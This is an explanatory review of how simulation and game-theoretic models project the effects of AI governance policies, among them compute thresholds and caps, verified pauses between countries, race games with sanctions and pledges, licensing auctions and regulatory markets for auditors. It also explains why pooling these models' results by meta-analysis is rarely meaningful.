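# Combining simulation-model estimates of AI governance policy effects across studies

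## What does it mean to combine simulation results on AI policy?

A simulation model of AI policy is a set of explicit assumptions about AI developers, regulators and risks, which a researcher runs on a computer or solves mathematically to project what a policy would do. Researchers have built such models for limits on computing power, for fines and subsidies, and for agreements to slow development. Combining their results means drawing one conclusion from several models, much as medical researchers draw one conclusion from several trials of the same drug. Medical researchers usually do this with meta-analysis, which statistically combines or compares results from separate studies.

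Models matter here because most AI rules are too new to have measured effects. US states were still trying a variety of approaches in June 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills with the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary frameworks. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. By November, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, had used a model to conclude that the accord would not slow development, since it lets each company choose its own speed. It was too soon to test that claim with data. More time would help only partly, because measuring a policy's effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the policy, and regulators can observe only what happened.

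A policymaker who finds several models with different answers will want one answer. What a single answer could mean depends on the policy, how each model calculates its result, and how the policymaker plans to use the answer.

### The policies

Several policies depend on training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two best-known cases. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and secure the system. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting duty at 10²⁶ operations, but that duty lapsed in 2025.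 One Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching the EU threshold in a week would take roughly 53,000 of them.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter for identifying models for regulators to examine, and they warn against using thresholds alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. A threshold does not stop anyone from training a large model, whereas a compute cap limits the computation or hardware a developer may use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) mentions such a limit as one specific rule that a regulator could write, and *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites proposals for treaties that would impose caps worldwide.

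Two simulation models of "licensing" may describe quite different rules. Licensing requires a developer to obtain permission before it acts, but the permission can cover different acts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) separates a licence to deploy a new model widely from a licence to develop one. A development licence could require a developer to protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Real proposals also combine licensing with other instruments. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a compute threshold determines who comes under scrutiny, only developers who accept oversight may train potentially risky systems, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part.

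### From assumptions to a policy effect

A policy effect is the difference between a model's outcome with the policy and its outcome under the baseline, which is either no policy or current policy. To calculate it, a researcher chooses inputs, sets rules for how people and technology behave, and runs the model for both cases.

Gan's model shows the full procedure. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Its inputs include three competing AI companies and computing capacity that doubles every six months. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of ending in catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. Both figures are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

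In the model, labs that devote more compute to research reach each level of capability sooner. The monthly hazard rises with capability and with how fast capability grows, and falls as safety researchers accumulate knowledge. The model adds up the monthly hazard over the whole period to get a total, H, and converts it to a probability, P = 1 − e^(−H). A total of 1.39 gives the 75 percent. Each lab chooses the share of compute it devotes to research for its own benefit. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

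In the baseline run, the labs put 50 percent of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The policy run requires all three labs to put the same share of compute into research, set at the level that maximizes their joint payoff. That share is 0.06 percent, and the labs take 69 months to finish. The risk of catastrophe falls to 5.8 percent, so the policy effect is a reduction of 69 percentage points.

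In that subtraction, only the risk under the common rule is a result of the model. The 75 percent risk at full speed is an input, because Gan scaled the hazard to produce it. Gan also set the strength of the commercial contest so that racing labs would choose a 50 percent research share. Choosing parameters so that a model reproduces data or stated target values is called calibration. When Gan recalibrates to a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent and the effect shrinks to 21 points. The effect depends as much on the policy's terms. In the original calibration, a common rule that may delay arrival by no more than 12 months leaves a 47 percent risk, an effect of 28 points. Gan therefore writes that the numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of catastrophe risk.

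### Kinds of simulation model

Simulation models differ most in how much behaviour they represent. A statistical projection represents almost none, since it extends past trends. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates the total compute available for AI, allocates the training share to AI models of different sizes according to patterns from 2017 to 2023, and counts how many would exceed a given threshold. In such a projection, the threshold does not affect what developers build, which is one sense in which a simulation model can be static.

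Game-theoretic models focus on strategic choice. Gan's model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing its own choice alone. Evolutionary game models instead describe how more successful strategies spread through a population. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) applies this method to a race between AI developers and finds three sets of conditions. Safe development is better for society and spreads under the first, while the same is true of fast, less careful innovation under the second. Regulation is needed only under the third, which lies between them, where safe behaviour would be better for everyone but loses out. Because the result depends on the conditions, there is no single effect to extract from the paper.

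An agent-based model simulates many individual actors who follow stated rules and interact. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) simulates firms that sell language models, users who weigh technology, price, safety and network effects, and a government that seeks to maximise social welfare. It compares a laissez-faire baseline with four policies: subsidies for open-source models, a tax on harmful side effects, a 35 percent cap on market share, and a combination of measures. It measures welfare with a composite index. The paper presents only the ranking of policies and relative changes in the index as reliable, so the index's absolute level has no meaning outside the model.

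System dynamics models quantities that accumulate, called stocks, and the flows that fill or drain them. A forum post from 2026, *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, describes a loop in which growing AI capability harms people, harm increases public grievance, grievance leads to regulation, and regulation slows capability. In a smaller version of the model, growth levels off only if the gap between capability and the limits on it turns into new limits faster than capability accelerates. If the two rates are equal, growth is linear, and if the limits lag, it stays exponential. The modellers had not yet varied their parameters systematically, and they treat the output mainly as a check on whether their causal story is coherent.

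In the newest kind of simulation, language models make some of the decisions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers over 40 monthly rounds. Language models play the organisations, for example as a developer's strategy team or an investment committee, while consumers follow fixed rules. The simulation can also run with simple decision rules in place of the language models. The paper draws its statistics from these more numerous rule-based runs and uses the language-model runs mainly to read the reasons behind decisions. The kinds also overlap. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language-model agents play regulator, developer and user in a game whose payoffs come from evolutionary game theory.

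### What a meta-analysis computes

Pooling means combining the results of several studies into one estimate. Let y_i be the effect that study i reports, and s_i its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move the result if researchers repeated the study. The pooled effect is a weighted mean:

pooled effect = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

The weights w_i depend on what the analyst assumes about the studies. Under the fixed-effect assumption, all studies estimate the same true effect and their results differ only by chance. The weights are then 1/s_i², so more precise studies count for more. Under the random-effects assumption, the true effect varies from study to study, perhaps because patients or doses differ. The weights are then 1/(s_i² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects, and the pooled figure estimates their average. In both cases the standard error of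 the pooled effect is 1/√(Σ w_i).

In an invented example, one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, with a standard error of 1, and another finds 4 points, with a standard error of 2. A fixed-effect model gives the trials weights of 1 and 0.25, and the pooled effect is 8.8 points with a standard error of 0.9. A random-effects model also accounts for heterogeneity, which is variation between studies beyond what chance within each study explains. τ² measures this variation. If τ² is 12, the weights are 1/13 and 1/16, which are nearly equal, so the pooled effect falls to 7.3 points and its standard error triples to 2.7.

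An average can be calculated from any list of numbers, but it is meaningful only if the studies measure the same outcome. The outcomes in the AI policy models above are a count of AI models, a probability of catastrophe and an index of welfare, and Dave and colleagues' main measure is the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction. These are different quantities, so no choice of weights would make their average meaningful.

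The standard errors must also reflect how much evidence each study provides. In a trial, the standard error s_i shrinks as researchers observe more patients. In a simulation with random elements, it shrinks as the computer repeats the run, which adds no information about the world. Gan's solved equations have no sampling error.

Finally, the standard formulas treat the studies as independent. Two other papers from late 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) on verified restraint between countries and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) on pacing rules, start from the same AI Futures Project example as Gan. All three use the example's 18 months, its 75 percent probability, and its judgement that outside risk assessment with a government ceiling on risk would cut that probability to 40 percent. Entering them as three separate studies would count one group's judgement three times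 and make their agreement look like confirmation.

### Three aims

"Combining" can stand for more than one purpose, and the conditions just described do not bind equally on each.

Someone who must weigh delay against a reduction in risk may want one average number. This is the most demanding aim because it requires a common outcome, meaningful weights and an account of shared inputs. The outputs must also be estimates of something real, since averaging hypotheses does not produce an estimate, however carefully an analyst chooses the weights. Many modellers deny that their outputs are such estimates. Dave and colleagues call their simulation a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) recommends agent-based and system dynamics models for testing AI rules before governments adopt them, but places their value in exposing unintended consequences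 and adaptive responses, "not in prediction".

A second aim is to explain why models give different results. Gan's effects of 69 and 21 points come from the same equations and the same rule, so they differ because of the assumed danger of full-speed development and the parameters refitted to it. This is useful even to someone who believes neither number, because it shows which input most needs further research. Differences between separate studies are harder to explain because their models differ in many features at once. The standard statistical way to try is meta-regression, a regression in which each observation is one study's result and the explanatory variables are the study's features.

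Another option is to check only which conclusions hold when the model changes. In both of Gan's calibrations, for example, a common rule makes catastrophe much less likely than racing does. But commercial competition is the main cause of the excess risk in only one of them. Averaged over two accounting methods, competition explains 65 percent of the gap when full-speed risk is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent. A proper test would change the behavioural rules as well as the inputs, for instance by comparing Gan's model of calculating labs with an evolutionary game. The models need to agree only on a direction or a ranking, so results expressed as a welfare index and as a probability can both be used. Agreement is still weak evidence where the models share their assumptions.

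### The state of the literature

Literature searches in late 2026 found no published pooled estimate of any AI governance policy's effect, and no organised comparison in which several teams ran their own models on one agreed AI policy scenario. Such work may exist outside the places searched, but the nearest examples found fall well short of either.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-Bench*, come closest. They give the same evidence about a policy to several simulation methods, including a single language model that reasons about all actors jointly, separate agents for each actor, and agents that communicate. All the methods must answer in the same format, so differences in the answers reflect the method. The team built its benchmark from public evidence, including legislative records, lobbying disclosures and corporate filings, because they say such simulations are hard to validate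 without comparing plausible behaviour with what happened. The comparison is controlled, but it covers only the team's own methods. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) does something similar on a smaller scale, comparing the behaviour of language-model agents with game-theoretic predictions for the same game between developers, regulators, users and commentators.

Synthesis is not prominent in plans for the field either. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) tabulates research designs for six areas. For studying how AI development and regulation shape each other, it lists game-theoretic and population models, scenario analysis, experiments and language-model simulations. Meta-analysis appears once in the table, under research on how language affects behaviour.

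## What do models of compute thresholds and caps project?

Compute limits are among the easier AI policies to model with data, because researchers can estimate how much compute past AI models used. But the simulation models measure different things. Some project how many AI models will pass a threshold, while another estimates how much past research a cap would have blocked. Gan's model calculates how long two rival countries would both keep to a pause while their computing capacity grew.

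### How many AI models will pass a threshold

A regulator who sets a threshold needs to know how many AI models it will cover, partly so that they can hire enough staff. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that number to the end of 2028. It uses 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in a database of notable AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. A model qualifies as notable if, for example, it is highly cited, widely used or expensive to train.

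The forecasters start from the total compute that developers will use for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in the median case. That rate combines the 6.3-fold yearly growth of training compute in the database with a separate forecast that total AI compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. The forecasters gave the slower rate three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective. They then assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for users, experiments and other work.

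The next step divides the training compute among AI models of different sizes. In past years the division followed a simple rule:

A(m) = m^k

In the formula A(m) = m^k, m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest, and A(m) is the share of all training compute that went to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models below a tenth of the largest account for 10 percent of the compute, and larger models account for the other 90 percent.

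To turn shares of compute into a number of models, the forecasters also need the size of the largest model. They pick its share of the year's training compute at random, between 5 and 50 percent. The simulation then adds models of random size to each size band until the band's compute runs out, and counts the models above each threshold. The forecasters repeat this process 1,000 times.

The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest depends strongly on the largest model's share of the year's compute. A typical model in this range uses about 0.32 times as much compute as the largest. If the largest uses 5 percent of the year's compute, a typical one uses 1.6 percent, and the 90 percent available is enough for about 57 of them. If the largest uses 50 percent, the same calculation gives about six.

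The median projection is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148). These are running totals, and the projected number of new models rises each year.

The projected number of covered models is much steadier if the threshold rises with the largest training run. If the rule covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest to date, the median is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, and the 90 percent intervals range from 6 to 35. This steadiness would help a regulator plan, but it comes largely from the forecasting method. The number of models near the largest depends on the largest model's share and on k, and the forecasters keep the range of each the same every year. Growth in total compute therefore makes all the models bigger without changing how many are near the largest.

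The intervals cover uncertainty about growth, k and the largest model's share. They do not cover gaps in the database, which omits many less prominent models, especially those far below the largest. The forecasters tried correcting for this by shifting compute towards smaller models, with k between 0.5 and 0.7. The median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP then rose to 359, above the main interval of 103 to 306, so that interval understates the range of plausible outcomes. Drawing the largest model's share evenly from its range instead lowered the median to 137.

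The forecasters also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90 percent interval. This supports the method less than a test on new data would, because data from the same years helped set the ranges for k and the largest model's share.

The median projection for the end of 2025 was 45 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 32 to 64. A later list from Epoch AI, whose newest entries date from about mid-2025, contains 33 models estimated to be above that level and another 22 that might be. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. The list is consistent with the projection, but it covers only about half of 2025, the first projected year. Searches in late 2026 found no newer count.

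Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the same kind of count with a different method. It estimates the largest model's training compute from spending on hardware for the largest training run, the price of computing power and the length of the run. It then distributes the expected number of notable models below that level, following the historical pattern. In the median scenario, 235 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. The figure is 61 if the largest cluster of chips costs only $30 billion by then and few developers compete at that scale, and 528 if spending reaches about $1 trillion and many do.

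Epoch AI's median projection for 2028, apparently for the start of the year, is about 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of only 47 for the end of 2027, with an interval of 27 to 81. It also projects 81 models for the end of 2028, but that is apparently a year later than the date of Epoch AI's similar figure. Both projections draw on the same database, so they would share its errors even if they agreed.

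Epoch AI ran a better test of its method by fitting a simplified version to data up to 2022 and using it to predict the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by five models on average. When the method was fitted only to data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5.

Both projections assume that the threshold does not affect what developers build or release, though both teams acknowledge that real rules could. The totals also differ from the number of models a regulator would legally oversee, because some developers will not offer their models in the regulator's jurisdiction.

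### What a cap would have blocked

The long-term value of a compute cap depends partly on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The compute required for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, developers could eventually build dangerous systems without exceeding the cap. But researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, so a strict cap might slow this progress.

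*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The study uses the original paper on each innovation to estimate the total operations (FLOP) in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design most language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

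Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have stayed within different compute caps. About half would have stayed within a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The shares alone do not establish that conclusion, because the count treats all 36 innovations as equally important and doesn't measure how much progress would be lost without the other half. If that half included the most useful ideas, the slowdown could be large. Barnett suggests that future research measure how much compute each innovation saves.

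Combining the two kinds of cap would also block more innovations. Barnett considers each cap separately, but of the 18 innovations in the paper's list that fit under a cap of 10²¹ operations, only about 11 clearly fit on eight H100s as well. Nine of the innovations needed almost no total compute, mostly because they were new ways of carrying out the same mathematics, but five of those nine needed more hardware than eight H100s. One technique for spreading training across many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

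The hardware result is also weaker because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure. Twelve of those 13 used more than 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, which puts them among the more demanding projects. Leaving them out may therefore make a hardware cap look less restrictive than it would have been. On the other hand, researchers could have run slower hardware for longer. Eight H100s at their rated speed perform about 2 × 10²² operations in a month, so an experiment requiring 10²³ would take about five months.

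Other omissions also bias the estimates in opposite directions. Published papers rarely report the compute used in failed experiments, and the sample leaves out innovations that companies kept secret. Both could make research appear to need less compute than it does. But researchers under a cap would probably use less compute, by running smaller experiments or abandoning poor ideas sooner. Barnett gives no uncertainty interval for the shares, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

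The result may also become outdated. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the total used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will require about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they would be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train leading models in 2025.

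### How long a pause could last while compute grows

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a policy that stops AI development without capping hardware. Two rival countries agree to pause research on more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research, and they monitor each other. During the pause, their installed compute keeps doubling every six months. Neither country's AI improves, but the added compute would let either country advance faster if it broke the agreement.

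One country starts six months ahead of the other. The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, though it has less to learn as the gap narrows. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. In the model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after a year of the pause would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. This catch-up time is the response window, in which the leader must detect the secret program and act. If the leader takes a month or two to restart its own program, the window shrinks by that much.

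Monitoring detects a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, so the probability of detection within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if detection leads to a race. It prefers to comply if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

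This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring at a rate of m detections a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so both countries will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, detections a month. At that rate, the window must last at least 6.89 months to deter cheating. The follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

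Even before month 18.9, the agreement can hold with weak monitoring. Given these payoffs, the lowest rate that deters cheating provides only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time, so a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

Almost every input is an assumption. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan fitted the follower's research speed and its rate of learning from the leader to those judgements. He assumed the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for detecting cheating by the leader. He also chose how much each country values survival and strategic control, and says that no evidence guides those values. Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a long way:

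| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would comply |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's window also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |
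| Catastrophe risks come from the simulation | 10.4 |

The last row shows a mismatch between the risks assumed in the model's main example and those from Gan's simulation of AI development. The example assumes a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race, while the simulation gives 2.3 percent for a full pause and 80 percent for a race. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works for about four months. If Gan instead calibrates the simulation to a 25 percent risk at full speed, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

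Gan describes the dates as boundaries that depend on the chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. His finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since any initial window is shorter after two years in all of his variations on how similar the two countries are.

Recent sales suggest slower growth in compute than Gan assumes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The comparison is rough because Gan's six-month doubling applies to installed compute in a future period of rapid AI progress. If compute grew more slowly than Gan assumes, the window would stay open longer.

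*Agreements Have a Clock* also simulates how a pause affects catastrophe risk, assuming that both countries comply. A 24-month pause lowers the risk from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to complete its AI development ends the danger from both. If each country's development remains dangerous until it is complete, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 79 percent. The main agreement example would not support either reduction, because voluntary compliance would end before month 24.

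These simulated risks come closest to a measure of harm. The main result of each model measures something else, and none of the outcomes below is a reduction in harm:

| Source | Policy | Baseline | Outcome and result | Unit | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | No separate baseline, since the threshold does not affect development | Models above the threshold: 165 or 81 | Number of AI models | End of 2028 |
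| Epoch AI | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | No separate baseline, for the same reason | Models above the threshold: 235 | Number of AI models | 2030 |
| Barnett | Cap at GPT-2's training compute, or at eight H100s | No cap, with all 36 innovations possible | Innovations still possible: about half under either cap | Share of past innovations | Innovations from 2014 to 2024 |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Verified pause by two countries | Both countries race | Last date at which both would comply: 18.9 | Months since the pause began | 36-month pause |

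## What do models of licences, fines, audits and shared speed limits project?

Models of fines, audits and speed limits base their projections on how developers respond to the rule, which counts of AI models above a compute threshold leave out. In these models, developers gain by finishing before their rivals but risk a disaster by going too fast, so a policy changes their behaviour only if it changes which choice benefits them more.

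Most of these models extend a simple race game from 2019, and their main outcome is how often developers follow safety precautions. Gan's model of three AI labs does not extend that game, and its main outcome is the probability of catastrophe. Few models cover licences.

### The race game

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled pairs of developers racing to be the first to dominate some field with AI. Reaching that goal takes W rounds of safe work. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which means following safety precautions at a cost, c, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and makes the developer s times as fast. The two developers split a small income, b, in each round according to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, which they share if they finish together. A developer who always plays UNSAFE has a probability p_r of a disaster that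 wipes out all its earnings.

The simulated population contains 100 developers. They tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally one tries a different strategy at random. The modellers calculate the share of time that each strategy dominates the population.

If the goal is close, the prize matters far more than the income from each round, and the average payoffs per round become simple. Measured in units of B/W, they are roughly:

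| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r)/2 |

The factor s appears because an unsafe winner finishes in fewer rounds and so earns more per round. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than s(1 − p_r)/2, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Whether safe play spreads is a different matter. It takes over more easily than unsafe play if it earns more in total against one rival of each kind. That requires 1/2 + 0 to exceed s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r)/2, or

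p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes a developer 50 percent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, the danger is so great that developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33 percent, they cut corners and earn more as a group by doing so. Between the two thresholds, they would all be better off playing safe, but a safe developer loses the prize to any unsafe rival, so unsafe play spreads. Regulation helps only in this middle region, which the paper calls the dilemma zone. With more than two developers in each race, the dilemma zone grows and the region of voluntary safety disappears, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners.

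These thresholds depend on a narrow measure of welfare, the developers' average payoff. At a disaster probability of 30 percent, two unsafe developers earn 0.525 each and two safe ones earn 0.5, so unsafe development counts as the better outcome. A regulator who also cared about people outside the race would want safety at lower levels of risk.

The advice can reverse if the goal is far away, because income from each round then matters more than the prize. In the paper's main example, b is 4 and c is 1. Without monitoring, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r), so cutting corners earns the group more at any disaster probability below 50 percent. At some of these lower risks, developers still play safe, either because monitoring catches unsafe work or because rivals would respond by cutting corners too. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should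 encourage risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring less. A regulator following the model would therefore need to know the speed advantage, the disaster probability and roughly how long the race will last, none of which the paper estimates from data.

### Sanctions and rewards

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added developers who play safe and punish rivals who don't. After an unsafe move, the punisher slows its rival down, perhaps by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but also loses some of its own speed.

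Strong sanctions can work even if they slow the punisher as much as the rival. In the example above, unsafe play has the advantage at disaster probabilities up to 78 percent without sanctions. If the sanction stops both developers completely, safe developers who punish have the advantage over unsafe ones at any probability above 33 percent, which covers the whole dilemma zone. If it removes three-quarters of the unsafe developer's speed, the threshold is about 56 percent in a race of 100 rounds. The unsafe developer can still win, but it takes so long that the prize is worth much less per round.

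Sanctions don't permanently remove unsafe play, though. Once everyone plays safe, punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same as other safe developers, so they can disappear by chance. Unsafe developers can then return, and the cycle repeats.

Sanctions can also reduce the group's earnings in the model. If they put little burden on the sanctioner and slow the target a lot, safe play can spread even where the disaster probability is below 33 percent and the group would earn more by taking risks. The paper calls this over-regulation. Whether it would be a mistake in reality depends on the harm to outsiders, which the model leaves out.

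These results are a poor guide to fines, because the sanctions slow developers down rather than take their money. The closest thing to a fine in the model is a rule that a developer caught cutting corners loses its income for that round. Adding this rule did not change the results for short races. In the paper's example, the prize is worth 100 per round of a safe race and the ordinary income only 4, so losing the income matters little to a developer with a good chance of winning. A fine would probably have to be large relative to the prize to have much effect.

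A rewarding developer plays safe and speeds up other safe developers, but this slows its own progress. Safe developers who accept this help without giving any always earn more, so rewarding developers remain rare. They still make safety more common, because they can displace unsafe developers before ordinary safe developers displace them in turn. In the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe play at least as much as rewards do, except where rewarding slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient even more. At low risk, rewards do not cause over-regulation. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when a technology's danger is unknown, and sanctions the stronger one when the danger is clearly high.

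### Pledges with penalties

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing only developers who have promised to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can make such a promise before each race. The agreement takes effect only if both developers accept it. A developer who accepts and then plays UNSAFE can face a sanction from the other developer or from an outside institution, while one who refuses can play UNSAFE without being sanctioned.

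At low risk, developers who refuse the pledge and cut corners dominate, which is the best outcome for the group by the model's measure. At intermediate risk, developers who make the pledge, keep it and punish violators are the most successful. They play UNSAFE against anyone who refuses to join, so refusing brings no speed advantage over them. At high risk, developers play SAFE without a pledge. The scheme therefore steers developers towards the better outcome at all three risk levels, and the regulator doesn't have to know which level applies.

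This result requires enforcement. If punishing a violator slows the punisher as much as it slows the violator, some developers make the pledge and break it. Each side must also be able to see whether the other is keeping its pledge. In the model, they learn this after every round, but real developers may find violations much harder to detect.

### Licences and minimum standards

Few models address licences directly. The closest that searches found in late 2026 is *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein and colleagues, 2024). In its model, companies submit AI systems to a regulator, which bars any that fall below a set level of compliance, much as it might refuse a licence to deploy. The regulator also rewards companies whose systems comply better than their competitors', since a minimum alone gives them no reason to exceed it. The scheme is an all-pay auction, so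 companies pay to comply whether or not they win a reward. In equilibrium, the companies that take part exceed the minimum.

The reward and the bar operate together, so this result does not isolate the effect of licensing. The regulator must also be able to measure compliance on a single scale. The scheme applies to finished models, whereas a licence to develop would apply before training begins.

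In one model, a minimum standard can raise or reduce safety, depending on how strict it is and which companies it covers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard, because the general-purpose developer moves first and can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. A stronger standard that covers both companies can raise safety and make both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part.

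### Who checks the developers

The race game assumes that companies are monitored. In practice, someone has to pay for audits, and an auditor may profit from doing little. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, studied this problem in a regulatory market, a form of licensing in which the government licenses private regulators to check AI companies, and companies must hire one before they can deploy an advanced system.

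Each private regulator decides whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe development. In the main example, a regulator that invests has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while one that doesn't invest catches nobody. Investing lowers a regulator's profit by 1 for each company it oversees. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how to behave, so they can develop safely if it has and unsafely if it hasn't.

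In one of two payment schemes, the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. A good regulator deters unsafe behaviour, so it has nobody to catch, earns no bounty and loses the 1 it invested. It does better by not investing. In the simulation, regulators stop investing and companies behave as they would without any regulatory market, so requiring every company to have a licensed regulator achieves nothing by itself.

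Under the alternative, which the paper calls a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. If companies play safe under good regulators and cut corners under poor ones, a regulator that invests keeps the payment and nets 0.2, while one that doesn't ends up with nothing. Many regulators in the dilemma zone then invest, and unsafe development becomes less common.

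If companies always cut corners, a good regulator keeps the payment only 36 percent of the time, the chance of catching both of two competitors. At a payment of 1.2, investing still loses money, so regulators have little reason to make the first move towards safety in a market where every company is unsafe. A payment above about 2.8 would make investment worthwhile even then, but it would also attract good regulators in low-risk markets and increase over-regulation. On average across many combinations of risk and speed, a detection rate near 60 percent brings companies' behaviour closest to what the model counts as best for the group. A much higher rate also has a drawback, because it discourages risks that the model treats as worthwhile.

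The vigilant incentive also requires the government to find out, at least afterwards, which regulators missed something. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend regulatory markets only alongside strong government monitoring. The regulators' payoffs do not include the cost of that monitoring.

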